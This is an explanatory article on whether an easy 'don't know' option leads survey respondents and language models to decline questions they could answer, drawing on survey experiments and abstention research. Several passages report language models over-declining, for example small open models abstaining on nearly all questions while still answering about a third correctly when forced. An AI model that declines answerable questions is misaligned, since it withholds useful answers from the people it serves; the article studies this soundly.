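# Does an easy way to decline make language models decline questions they could answer?

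## What a decline can mean and how to tell

Survey questionnaires often include a "don't know" or "no opinion" option. Developers now give language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a similar option by adding an "I don't know" choice to test questions, telling a model in its instructions that it may decline, or training it to do so. The option is meant to keep a person who has never heard of a bill before parliament from inventing a view of it, or a model with no reliable information about an obscure singer from making up a birthplace. But it may also lead people and models to decline questions they could have answered well.

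Survey researchers have argued for decades about what it means when people choose a "no opinion" option. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) describes two positions. Many experienced practitioners expect the option to take pressure off people who have no opinion to report. The opposing view, based on the theory of satisficing, is that the option discourages some people from working out opinions they do hold, because they settle for an acceptable-looking response to avoid the mental work of finding the best one.

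A model declines, or abstains, when it gives no answer, either by choosing an option to decline or by saying so in free text. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on declining in language models, distinguishes three grounds for declining: the question has no clear answer, the model lacks confidence in its answer, or answering would conflict with human values. Safety refusals are the third kind. They depend on whether a request looks disallowed and don't show what the model knows.

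### Four outcomes

When a question has a right answer, crossing what the respondent did with what the respondent could have done gives four outcomes.

| | Could have answered correctly | Could not have answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered** | Right answer | Error, or a lucky guess |
| **Declined** | Over-declining | Ignorance, correctly reported |

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division to language models, calling it "knowledge quadrants". It counts separately the questions that a model can answer but refuses to.

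A decline rate adds up the bottom row, so it doesn't show how many of the declined questions could have been answered. Suppose two people each decline 40 of 100 four-option questions, a decline rate of 40%, and an examiner then makes them answer those 40. One gets 10 right, about what blind guessing would produce, and the other gets 36 right.

Some of the usual measures for models account for whether a question is answerable, but not for whether the particular model could answer it. Wen and colleagues list an "over-conservativeness score", which is the share of questions a model declines among those that human labellers marked as ones a system should answer. A model that declines 60 of 100 answerable trivia questions scores 0.60 whether it would have got 55 of the 60 right or only 5.

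To fill in the right-hand and left-hand columns, a researcher has to find out what the respondent would have said without the option. Researchers can get these forced answers by removing the option or by pressing for a best guess. This is easier with models than with people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question many times in separate conversations, with no memory carried between them. Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and, in their main setting, counted the question as known only if all ten were right. That cutoff is a choice, and under it a question that the model gets right nine times in ten counts as unknown, so declining it counts as a success.

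Opinion questions have no answer key, so researchers rely on indirect signs of quality, such as whether people give the same answer when asked again later. Krosnick and colleagues used this measure, among others.

### When answering is worth the risk

If knowing comes in degrees, a respondent needs some point at which to stop answering. A scoring rule supplies one. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a decline 0, and an error cost λ points (lambda, the error penalty). A respondent whose chance of being right is p can expect, from answering,

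p − λ(1 − p).

This is above zero exactly when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. With no penalty it is 0, so even a wild guess does no harm. It rises to 0.50 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 3, and 0.90 at λ = 9.

The rule appears in several notations. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use it as above, as a reward for training models. *TIAR* (2026) treats the common special case of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a decline and −1 for a mistake, which fixes the threshold at 0.50 however hard the questions are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which makes the threshold equal to t. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, reward the decline itself. A decline scores b, a right answer scores r and a wrong answer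 scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when pr exceeds b. They relate this to Chow's 1970 rule for when to answer and when to abstain.

School examinations penalized wrong answers long before language models existed. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1988) explains the "correction for guessing", which deducts 1/(C − 1) points for an error on a question with C options. With four options, λ is 1/3 and the threshold is 0.25, the same as chance. A blind guesser neither gains nor loses on average, so anyone who can rule out one wrong option should answer. Yet Frary reports that examinees who go back and answer questions they had left blank are right more often than chance predicts. He attributes their reluctance to answer partly to timidity and partly to a mistaken belief that random guessing lowers the score. In effect, these examinees act as if λ were larger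 than it is.

Whether a respondent follows the threshold also depends on how well it can judge p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) states that a scoring rule gives the model an incentive but not knowledge of its own chances. A model might instead decline questions that resemble those it learned to decline. To check for this, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes both the model's confidence and numerical descriptions of each question's meaning and structure in its statistical analysis, which allows it to compare the two explanations.

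A simpler check relies on the fact that, if a respondent's beliefs stay fixed, raising the threshold can turn answers into declines but never a decline into an answer. Moon (2026) applied this check to 12 versions of four small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. At a stated threshold of 0.75, adding one line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average decline rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point. A model can therefore decline nearly every question even when its declines don't depend on the stated threshold.

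### Adding the cost of effort

The threshold so far treats an answer as free to produce. Let c be the cost of working it out, measured in the same points, and let p now be the chance of being right once the work is done. Answering pays when

p − λ(1 − p) − c > 0, that is, when p > (λ + c)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, deducting half a point for effort raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75. Raising the penalty to λ = 3 with no deduction for effort also gives a threshold of 0.75. A model that avoids effort and one that avoids errors could therefore decline the same questions.

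Experiments can separate the two explanations by changing one quantity at a time. If respondents decline to save effort, declines should rise with c even when attainable accuracy, the share of questions they get right after doing the work, is held fixed. If they decline out of caution, declines should depend on p and λ, and lowering c should have little effect. The two are difficult to separate in practice because harder questions usually have both higher c and lower p, so both explanations predict more declines on hard questions than on easy ones.

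A respondent who wants to save effort may decline, but may also give a careless answer. Suppose a respondent is right 30% of the time with a snap answer and 80% of the time after some work. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 1, the snap answer averages −0.4 points, the worked answer 0.6 − c, where c is the effort of working measured in points, and a decline 0. This respondent works when c is below 0.6 and declines when it is above. Without the penalty, the snap answer averages +0.3 and always beats declining, so a lazy respondent guesses. Opinion surveys impose no explicit penalty, so explaining "don't know" as satisficing requires another factor, perhaps the embarrassment of a foolish answer or a decline that takes even less effort than a guess.

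A respondent may also know the answer but be averse to giving it because of its content. This aversion does not shrink as p rises. If it outweighs the one point available, the respondent declines even when certain.

| Reason for declining | What should raise declines | Accuracy when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | More obscure questions | Near chance |
| Saved effort | Higher c, with p and λ unchanged | High, provided the respondent then does the work |
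| Caution | Lower p or higher λ | Below the answer threshold, if the respondent judges p well |
| Unwillingness | A less welcome answer, at the same p | High, if the respondent gives in |

The wording of a decline option can affect several of these. Warning the model about mistakes may raise the apparent λ, and telling it that "I don't know" is a perfectly good reply may give declining a value of its own.

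### What effort could cost a model

For people, c is mostly time and fatigue. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) used response time as their measure in an online experiment, reported in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The 83 participants in their analysis took longer over questions marked as worth more points than over unmarked questions.

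A language model does not tire, and if each question arrives in a fresh conversation, earlier questions do not make later ones harder to answer. Somebody pays for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answers, but that expense can influence the model's behaviour only if it affects the training or the conditions under which the model runs.

Training sometimes penalises models for writing at length. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping their written reasoning once they had established whether a question lacked necessary information, and took reward away if they continued. Mohamadi and colleagues penalised replies to logic puzzles that ran past 4,096 tokens. The penalty was 0.5λ however far a reply ran over, so at λ = 10 an overlong reply lost five points. Because λ also set the penalty for errors, some of the extra declining at high λ could reflect the length limit rather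 than caution about errors, but it is hard to say how much.

Limits at run time work differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of tokens that one model could use for reasoning and the "reasoning effort" setting of another, OpenAI's o1. A hard limit of this kind stops the model before it has finished, which can lower p itself, so the limit is not really a c. A model that declines more often as a result may be right to. The effort prediction does not apply here because it assumes that attainable accuracy stays fixed.

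A model can save effort even when it isn't penalised for using it. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule under which a model stops reasoning as soon as the expected value of continuing falls below a fixed reward for declining. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with no penalty for the tokens used. Raising the reward for declining still saves more computation, because the model gives up on doubtful attempts sooner. This can look like unwillingness to make an effort, but the model stops only because its chance of success is too low.

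### Estimating hidden knowledge

Forced answers need a correction before they reveal how much a respondent knew, since some will be lucky. Suppose a share h of the declined questions had answers the respondent knew, and the respondent guesses blindly on the rest, with chance accuracy g. Forced-answer accuracy a is then

a = h + (1 − h)g,

a relation that Chernoff (1962), in *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, used to estimate how many people knew an answer. Solving for h gives the share of hidden knowledge:

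h = (a − g)/(1 − g).

If a respondent declines 100 questions with four options each, then gets 40 right when forced to answer, chance accuracy is 0.25 and h = (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20. This corresponds to knowing 20 answers and guessing the other 80, with 20 of those guesses correct. With only 100 questions, sampling error alone gives h a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.33.

Correcting for guessing can change the estimate considerably. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that, once the "Unknown" option was removed, models were right on about 66% of the true/false items they had previously declined. Guessing would get half of these items right, so h, the share the models knew, is about 0.32 rather than two thirds.

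The formula's weak point is its assumption that every answer is either known or guessed blindly. In *Using guess*, a guide to software for such corrections, Sood (2026) gives the example of someone who cannot name the prime minister of France but recognises one of the options as the king of Sudan. If that person rules out one of four options on every question and guesses among the rest, a is 0.33 and the formula gives h = 0.11, although the person knew none of the answers. False beliefs lower h and can make it negative. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, a review of the testing literature, lists partial knowledge and differences in people's willingness to gamble among the problems that undermine the model behind the formula.

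The value of h cannot show on its own whether declines were a mistake. If a respondent is 60% sure of every answer on four-option questions, the formula gives h = 0.47 regardless of λ, which suggests a lot of withheld knowledge. With λ = 3, the threshold is 0.75 and answering would lose 0.6 points a question on average, so declining every time is the right policy. With λ = 1, the same respondent would gain an average of 0.2 points a question by answering, so declining would be a mistake.

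In a real example from Moon's results, the open model OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 short-answer questions when given a threshold of 0.5 and the line naming "I abstain". When it was told never to abstain, 32% of its answers to those 483 questions were right. Blind guessing almost never succeeds on short-answer questions, so h is about 0.32 here too. If the model had no way to tell its good answers from its bad ones, declining them all was sensible. Moon therefore also asked each model how likely its own answer was to be right, corrected those estimates against the answer key, and used a simple external rule to decide which answers to give. At the same threshold, this method gave answers to 46% of the 500 questions, averaged over the 12 model versions, and 71% of those answers were correct. The models had at least some usable information about which questions to attempt, but they left much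 of it unused when they chose for themselves which questions to decline.

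## Saving effort: the survey experiments behind the worry

The suspicion that people use "don't know" to avoid the effort of answering comes from research on opinion surveys. Survey designers originally added the option because they worried that people with no opinion were making one up on the spot.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Answers were least stable on whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business.

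Converse tested a stark explanation of the answers to that question, in which some people hold a fixed opinion, everyone else answers at random, and nobody genuinely changes their mind. If this is right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must have been answering at random, so the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. People who stayed on the same side would be a mixture of those with a fixed opinion and those who happened to give the same random answer twice, and Converse calculated an expected correlation of 0.47 for them. The actual correlations were 0.004 for those who switched and 0.49 for those who didn't. The explanation fitted other policy questions less closely.

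Unstable answers could also come from badly written questions. To check, Converse picked out people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers to the standard questions on it were much more stable. The same wording worked well for people who cared about the issue. Converse concluded that much of the public had no meaningful opinion on issues that politicians had fought over for years, and that analysts should leave these people out when describing opinion on them. Answers given without a meaningful opinion became known as "non-attitudes".

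A "don't know" option seems a simple way to let such people leave themselves out. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1998) report in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* that offering one on ordinary opinion questions often raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points, while the balance among the other answers stays much the same. In 1993 a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government agency, on surveys that put a money value on environmental damage. The panel recommended asking people how they would vote on a programme with a stated cost, and letting them say that they would not vote. It wanted to imitate real referendums, in which people can stay at home, according to a working-paper version of the same study (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1995).

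An older experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser shows how much a "no opinion" option can change survey results. They asked Americans whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States, and whether Arab nations were really working for peace with Israel. When the questions didn't explicitly offer "no opinion", people who trusted one side had a strong tendency to trust the other. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, and the analysts dropped those who said no, the relation disappeared. One explanation, based on the idea of non-attitudes, is that the option removed people who were answering both questions from a vague feeling about foreigners. But Krosnick and Alwin (1987) point out in *Satisficing* that it is hard to know which result to believe, because people could be avoiding thought either by saying "don't know" when the option is there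 or by giving an opinion when it isn't.

### The work of answering

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for a habit found in many kinds of problem-solving, and Krosnick and Alwin applied it to interviews. Survey respondents have to do a lot of thinking for little reward. Some enjoy expressing themselves or want to help the government make better decisions, but Krosnick and Alwin suspected that many satisfy these wishes early in the interview and then grow tired and impatient.

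Jon Krosnick developed the idea into a general theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). Answering an opinion question properly takes four steps. If an interviewer asks whether the government should spend more on flood defences, the respondent has to work out what the question means, search memory for relevant information, combine it into a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the answers offered.

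In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps, but less thoroughly. Somebody might remember one flooded village, stop there and say "yes". In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the judgement and picks an answer that will look reasonable to the interviewer.

How likely people are to do either depends on the difficulty of the question, their ability and their motivation. A question is harder if it uses unfamiliar words or calls for memories that are hard to retrieve. Ability includes general skill at this kind of thinking and practice in thinking about the topic. Motivation can fall because the topic seems unimportant, because nobody will hold the respondent to the answer, or because the interview has gone on too long. The three should also compound one another, so that a hard question burdens a tired respondent who finds such questions difficult far more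 than it burdens a practised and willing one.

A decline option suits strong satisficing, in which people have given up searching their memory and need a reply that requires no search and that the interviewer will accept. An interviewer who reads out "or do you have no opinion on this?" offers such a reply and shows that it is acceptable. Without the option, respondents have to volunteer a "don't know" and risk looking uncooperative.

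They could also take a different shortcut, such as agreeing with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. Krosnick and Alwin looked for another, giving many items the same rating, in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Part of the sample rated how important 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners, are in a child. Nearly 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with more education varied their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.25, which fitted the part of the theory about ability. Parents varied theirs no more than people without children, although the theory predicted that they would, since the subject should matter more to them.

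These results also complicate the comparison between surveys with and without a decline option. Removing the option takes away only one way to save effort. Some people who would have declined may then think about the question, while others may just tick the middle of the scale.

### Three surveys with and without the option

Krosnick and colleagues tested the theory with nine experiments in three household surveys. The experiments were split-ballot, meaning that some respondents, chosen at random, heard a version of a question with a "no opinion" option and others heard a version without it.

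| Survey | Declined without the option | Declined with the option | Where the option had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: party identification | 1.0% | 12.5% | |
| Study 2: vote on an oil-spill programme | 4.7% | 17.2% | Less education; secret ballot |
| Study 3: other opinion questions | 6% | 29% | Late in the interview; low reported effort |

Study 1 asked about party identification, meaning which party, if any, people feel they belong to. In Converse's interviews, Americans' party loyalties had been far more stable than their opinions on policy, so few people should have been inventing an answer. But offering a "no opinion" option raised the share who declined by 11.5 points. If the option had screened out people who were answering at random, the remaining answers should have been more consistent when people were asked again later, but they were not. This evidence is not clear-cut,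 though, because someone with no interest in either party may be describing themselves accurately by choosing "no opinion".

Study 2 used the kind of vote the government panel had in mind. It concerned Prince William Sound in Alaska, where the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled oil in 1989. Interviewers described the damage and a plan to have escort ships accompany tankers through the sound. The plan would cost each household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, set at random for each respondent. Respondents then said whether they would vote for or against the plan. In one version, the interviewer added the words "or would you not vote".

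The option raised the rate of declining by 20.0 points among the least educated respondents, compared with 4.4 points among the most educated. It also had a larger effect when people marked a secret ballot than when they told the interviewer their vote. A sensible voter should be less likely to support the plan at $120 than at $10, so the researchers measured answer quality by sensitivity to price. Offering the option did not significantly change that sensitivity.

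Carson and colleagues analyzed part of this survey more closely, covering 300 people who were not offered the option and 322 who were. They counted declines as votes against. Support fell by about 34 points in both groups as the price rose from $10 to $120, from 67.8% to 33.3% without the option and from 73.2% to 38.8% with it.

The effect was largest in Study 3, where declining rose from 6% to 29%. People were more likely to choose the option if the question came late in the interview or if they said they had put little effort into answering.

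### Whether the extra answers carried information

If only people with nothing to report declined, leaving out the option to decline should add random answers to the data. Krosnick and colleagues simulated this by taking the responses of people who had been offered the option, replacing each decline with a random answer, and recalculating the measure of quality. They could then compare the result with the real answers of people who had never been offered the option. If the real answers did better than the simulated ones, at least some of the extra answers contained information.

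The random answers correspond to chance accuracy in the formula for hidden knowledge. They predictably weaken any real pattern in the data, even without an answer key.

In Study 1, the option made a difference of 11.5 points, so about 12% of the answers in the version without it were extra. If everyone else's answers had a correlation of 0.80 between the two interviews, and the extra answers were random but otherwise spread like the rest, the overall correlation would drop to about 0.71. Two groups of a few hundred people would usually be enough to detect this drop.

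The price test in Study 2 is less sensitive. Suppose that support among people who answer despite having the option falls by 40 points between the lowest and the highest price. Removing the option adds answers that make up about 13% of the total. The drop in support shrinks to about 35 points if those added answers are random, but stays at 40 if they are as sensitive to price as the rest. The argument about this survey therefore depends on a difference of about five points. In the part analysed by Carson and colleagues, the difference between the drops with and without the option has a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. Using the middle prices and the rest of the interviews would narrow that margin, but five points would still be hard to detect.

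Finding "no significant change" in sensitivity to price is therefore weak evidence that the extra answers were good. The simulation tests this more directly, but in Study 2 it reached only p < 0.10, not the usual 0.05. The result weakly suggests that some of the people who declined had real preferences, but it doesn't show how many.

Consistency over time has a different weakness as a measure of quality. A respondent who always takes the same shortcut, such as agreeing with every statement, will be consistent without having considered the question. Sensitivity to price partly avoids this problem, because the respondent has to take in at least one fact about the proposal.

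An earlier study also found no evidence that the option improves the data. In *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, McClendon and Alwin (1993) ran split-ballot experiments in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio. They tested whether first asking people if they had an opinion made their answers more reliable, meaning freer of random error, on questions about lawyers, self-esteem and anomia (a feeling of estrangement from society). It did not, and it may have made the answers on self-esteem less reliable. Nearly everyone has some view of their own self-esteem, so the option had little random error to remove there.

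### What the decliners would have said

Carson and colleagues asked how people who chose "would not vote" would have voted if that option had not been offered. Below, their percentages are converted back into numbers of people and regrouped.

| | Option not offered (300 people) | Option offered (322 people) |
|---|---|---|
| For the plan | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| Against the plan | 40.7% | 30.4% |
| Declined | 6.7% | 17.7% |

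The share voting against fell by ten percentage points, while the share voting for hardly changed. Carson and colleagues concluded that most of the people who chose "would not vote" would otherwise have voted against the plan. They also found no significant difference between the characteristics that predicted a vote against and those that predicted "would not vote".

If that is right, these people did have a preference, which counts against the non-attitude explanation. People answering at random would have split evenly, and the option should then have cut the "for" vote by five or six points, but it fell by only 0.8. With samples of this size, though, the 95% interval runs from a drop of about nine points to a rise of about seven, so an even split remains possible.

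The survey was also unusual. Respondents had just heard 20 minutes of carefully tested information, and the interviewer had listed reasons for voting against the plan immediately before the vote. Carson and colleagues suggest that anyone still in favour after that was probably sure of their view and had little use for an option to decline. In ordinary surveys, which move quickly from one topic to the next, supporters of a proposal may be less certain.

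How analysts treat declines can affect the survey's main result, the amount people are willing to pay. When Carson and colleagues counted declines as votes against, they estimated the average at no less than $52.81 without the option and $54.01 with it. When they left declines out, the estimates were $57.27 and $66.97. The difference between those last two figures is not statistically significant, but leaving declines out still raised the estimate with the option by almost $13.

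### Effort or ignorance

According to *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, a 2024 article that reassesses the question, the results of Krosnick and colleagues made it "conventional wisdom" that the option is mainly an invitation to satisfice. Krosnick and colleagues' own conclusion was more cautious: offering the option "may preclude measurement of some meaningful opinions". They could not tell why any particular person had declined, because that would have required asking the person at least one more question. Their argument that people declined to save effort therefore rests on which groups declined more and under what conditions, and most of these patterns have another possible explanation.

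Krosnick and colleagues used education as a measure of cognitive skill, and the difference between 20.0 and 4.4 points is large. But people with less schooling also tend to know less about politics, so they should decline more often even if everyone who declines is being honest. Carson and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for income, environmental attitudes and beliefs about the plan. In it, neither a low nor a high level of education clearly predicted choosing "would not vote" over voting for the plan. The regression included only 30 "would not vote" answers, however, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

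People in Study 3 judged their own effort. Someone who has said "no opinion" to several questions in a row may conclude that they didn't try very hard, in which case declining led to the report of low effort rather than the reverse. People who know little about a subject may also put in less effort because they have nothing to remember.

The secret ballot is more informative, because it counts against the idea that people used "would not vote" to hide their opposition politely from the interviewer. Secrecy should then have made the option less attractive, but the option had a larger effect. One possible explanation, from Krosnick's theory, is that people try less hard when nobody will see their answer. Another is that people with no opinion may be embarrassed to admit it to an interviewer and find it easier on a secret ballot, in which case the extra declines under secrecy are honest.

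Study 3 had a low response rate, between 21% and 24%. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two versions of a question, since the version each participant heard was chosen at random. But applying the rise from 6% to 29% to the whole population is risky. The people who agreed to take part may have been more patient than average, in which case the study would understate how readily people choose the option that takes less effort.

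The strongest evidence that people chose the no-opinion option to save effort is that it appealed most to less educated people when the question came late in the interview. Lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain this, because people don't know less at the end of an interview than they did at the beginning.

A small calculation shows why effort would produce this pattern. Suppose the effort of working out an answer is dt/s, where d is the difficulty of the question, t is the respondent's tiredness and s is their skill. For a question with d = 0.2, let t rise from 1 early in the interview to 2 near the end. The effort rises from 0.2 to 0.4 for a skilled respondent with s = 1, and from 0.4 to 0.8 for a less skilled one with s = 0.5. Suppose also that people decline when the effort is greater than the value they place on giving a proper answer, and that this value is spread evenly between 0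 and 1 in both groups. The skilled group declines 20% of the time early and 40% late, while the less skilled group goes from 40% to 80%. The gap doubles from 20 to 40 points, whereas it would stay at 20 if ignorance alone caused the declines.

This result depends on tiredness multiplying the burden of a hard task. If tiredness added the same burden for everyone, both groups would decline more often by the same amount and the gap between them would not change. The pattern in Study 3 therefore fits Krosnick's claim that low ability and low motivation compound each other, as well as the general idea that people decline to save effort.

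Defenders of the non-attitude view could reply that the late questions were more obscure, especially to less educated people. They could also reply that respondents learned during the interview that the interviewer accepted "no opinion" without fuss, so people who really had no opinion became less embarrassed to admit it. There may have been more such people among the less educated. Both replies need an extra assumption, whereas the theory of satisficing predicted the pattern from the start.

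## What people know when they are pressed to answer

The survey experiments on satisficing gave only indirect evidence of what people who declined would otherwise have said. Factual questions allow a more direct test. If someone says "don't know" when asked how long a US senator's term lasts, an interviewer can press for a guess and see whether it is six years. Researchers who have tried this have mostly found that people who decline factual questions know little about the answers.

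### The case for hidden knowledge

Surveys usually measure political knowledge by adding up the right answers to a short quiz, so a "don't know" counts the same as a mistake. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak objected to this in *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (1999) and proposed methods that treat the two responses separately. According to the summary in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (Sturgis, Allum and Smith, 2008), he and his colleagues went on to argue that some people guess more readily than others, partly because of their personalities, so a "don't know" option makes the public look less informed than it is and distorts comparisons between groups. Mondak recommended using multiple-choice questions with no explicit option to decline, as educational tests do.

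Suppose two people each know the answers to four of ten multiple-choice questions with four options each. One declines the other six and scores 4. The other guesses on those six and scores 5.5 on average, and so looks better informed despite knowing no more.

*Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* describes a 2004 study in which Mondak and Anderson attributed a substantial part of the gap between men's and women's quiz scores to differences in how they respond when unsure. Lizotte and Sidman later estimated that guessing accounted for nearly 36% of the gap.

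However, guessing can distort scores even when people decline only questions they know nothing about. In the example, the cautious person didn't know the other six answers. Removing the option to decline would make the two people's scores comparable, but only because the cautious person would also get an average of 1.5 answers right by luck. If people decline questions they know something about, they should do better than chance when they have to answer them.

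### Asking for a best guess

Sturgis, Allum and Smith offered a "don't know" option and then asked the people who chose it for their best guess. The guesses were not significantly better than chance, which puts h, the share of hidden knowledge, at about zero.

A result at chance level doesn't rule out a small amount of hidden knowledge. With 500 guesses on four-option questions, sampling error alone could hide an h of about 0.05. False beliefs could also offset some knowledge. If 5% of the people who declined knew the answer, 15% were sure of a wrong one and the rest guessed blindly, exactly a quarter would be right. But people who feel sure of an answer, even a wrong one, have little reason to decline.

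Laziness is harder to rule out, because someone who says "don't know" to avoid searching their memory may also pick an option at random when asked to guess. Their guess would then be no better than chance, even if they could have remembered the answer with a little effort.

In 2011 Robert Luskin and John Bullock published a randomised experiment that compared separate groups, so it didn't depend on people reconsidering a question they had just declined. Interviewers discouraged "don't know" answers in one group. If people were declining questions they could answer, this group should have gained more right answers than lucky guesses could explain. Luskin and Bullock found no evidence of such hidden knowledge. *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* (2021) reports the same result on two online survey platforms, but not among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

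In the group that Luskin and Bullock discouraged from declining, 60.7% of answers were right. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) report in *A Measurement Gap* that correcting for guessing lowers this figure to 47.1%, assuming all guesses are blind. On that assumption, about 22% of the right answers were lucky guesses.

However, not all guesses are blind. Shen and colleagues randomly assigned 1,253 Mechanical Turk workers to different versions of nine questions on politically charged facts, such as where Barack Obama was born. In a version with no "don't know" option and nothing to discourage guessing, people were 35 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their party. The gap shrank to 21 points in a version that offered the option, told people not to guess and left out hints about what others believed. Shen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to people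 who didn't know the answer and picked one that favoured their side. Such guesses are right more often than chance when the true answer favours the guesser's side and less often when it doesn't, so an estimate of h from a few political questions could be too high or too low.

### How often people decline what they know

Cor and Sood's *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* uses a statistical model of learning with a fixed assumption that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know". It cites four earlier works for this estimate, including those by Sturgis and colleagues and by Luskin and Bullock.

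This 3% and h both measure how many people decline despite knowing the answer, but the 3% is a share of everyone who knows it, and h is a share of everyone who declines. The two can differ widely. Suppose 50 people in 100 know an answer, 3% of them decline anyway, and half of the other 50 decline because they don't know. Then 1.5 of the 26.5 declines come from people who know the answer, and h is about 0.06. On an easier question that 90 people know, the same rates give 2.7 such declines out of 7.7, so h is about 0.35, even though people are just as willing to report what they know.

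In *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, Jessee (2015) used an item response model to estimate how much each person knows from their answers to all the questions, and how likely people at each level of knowledge are to get a given question right, get it wrong or decline. People who declined knew less than people who gave a wrong answer. If declines often hid partial knowledge, the people who declined should have known more.

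This could be because many mistakes require some knowledge. Someone who says that senators serve for four years may be thinking of the president's term. The result held for people who scored high and low on each of five standard personality traits, which counts against the idea that "don't know" means different things for different personalities. But the result concerns people's general level of knowledge, and a poorly informed person can still know the answer to a particular question they declined.

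The share of people who decline a question also indicates how confident the others are in their answers. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, examined 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. The percentage of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation between questions in the other respondents' average confidence. In a set of questions about two recent presidents and ten contenders for the 2020 Democratic nomination, it explained more than 90%.

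Graham explains this with an answer threshold. If certainty on one question is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, and people answer only when theirs is above 0.4, a quarter of them decline and the rest have an average certainty of 0.7. If certainty on a more obscure question is spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the same threshold makes half of them decline, and the average among the rest is 0.6.

This supports the view that people decline because they are unsure. But the same correlation could appear if people declined in order to save effort, since obscure questions also take more thought.

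### Opinions that appear when the option is missing

For *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, the political scientists Mads Elkjær and Christopher Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans in an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies, on subjects from abortion to the estate tax. The survey ran in late 2022. Half of the respondents saw a "don't know" option, and everyone could skip any question.

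People left 10 of 19,240 questions unanswered (0.05%) when they had no option to decline, and declined or skipped 2,868 (15%) when they had one. With the option, the rate ranged from about 6% for questions on the minimum wage to 38.5% for those on the estate tax.

Later in the survey, respondents answered three of the questions again, with the "don't know" option added for those who hadn't had it and removed for those who had. One person complained that they had said "don't know" about the estate tax and still had no idea a few pages later. They asked the researchers to regard their second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

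People who gave an opinion when they could have declined were more confident in it than people who weren't offered that option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The difference was 0.07 on the minimum wage and 0.6 on the estate tax. On a four-point scale from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure", average confidence about the estate tax was 3.00 without the option and 3.39 with it. If the option changed only who answered, the 38.5% who would have declined must have averaged about 2.4, roughly halfway between "not very sure" and "fairly sure".

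The difference in confidence doesn't help much in deciding between the two explanations. Elkjær and Wlezien argue that satisficing gives little reason to expect such a difference. But people who have to work out an opinion on the spot may well feel less sure of it than people who already had one, and they also have the most effort to save by declining.

The direction of the extra answers is more informative. If people without an opinion choose at random, removing the option should move the results towards 50–50, especially among people who know little about politics. Elkjær and Wlezien classed respondents as low-information if they got at most one of five factual questions right.

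When the option was available, 39% of the low-information respondents who gave an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax. Without the option, they split almost evenly. This group also moved closer to an even split on abortion (by 7.2 percentage points), an infrastructure bill (5.6), and military service by transgender people (5.0), although the last shift was not statistically significant. High-information respondents, who got at least four of the five questions right, hardly moved on any of these issues.

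The ten-point shift on the estate tax is larger than random answers would produce. About 56% of the low-information group declined this question when they could. If everyone who declined had tossed a coin instead, support for keeping the tax would have risen from 39% to about 45%, but it rose to almost 50%. Sampling error could explain the difference, because the 95% interval around the shift runs from about 2 to 18 points.

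Other results fit satisficing. On capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, low-information respondents' answers didn't move closer to an even split when they couldn't decline. Among better-informed people, the balance of opinion was generally much the same whether or not they could decline, although the high-information group declined to answer nearly 11% of the time when it could. The people who declined would apparently have divided much like everyone else, so many of them probably had a preference.

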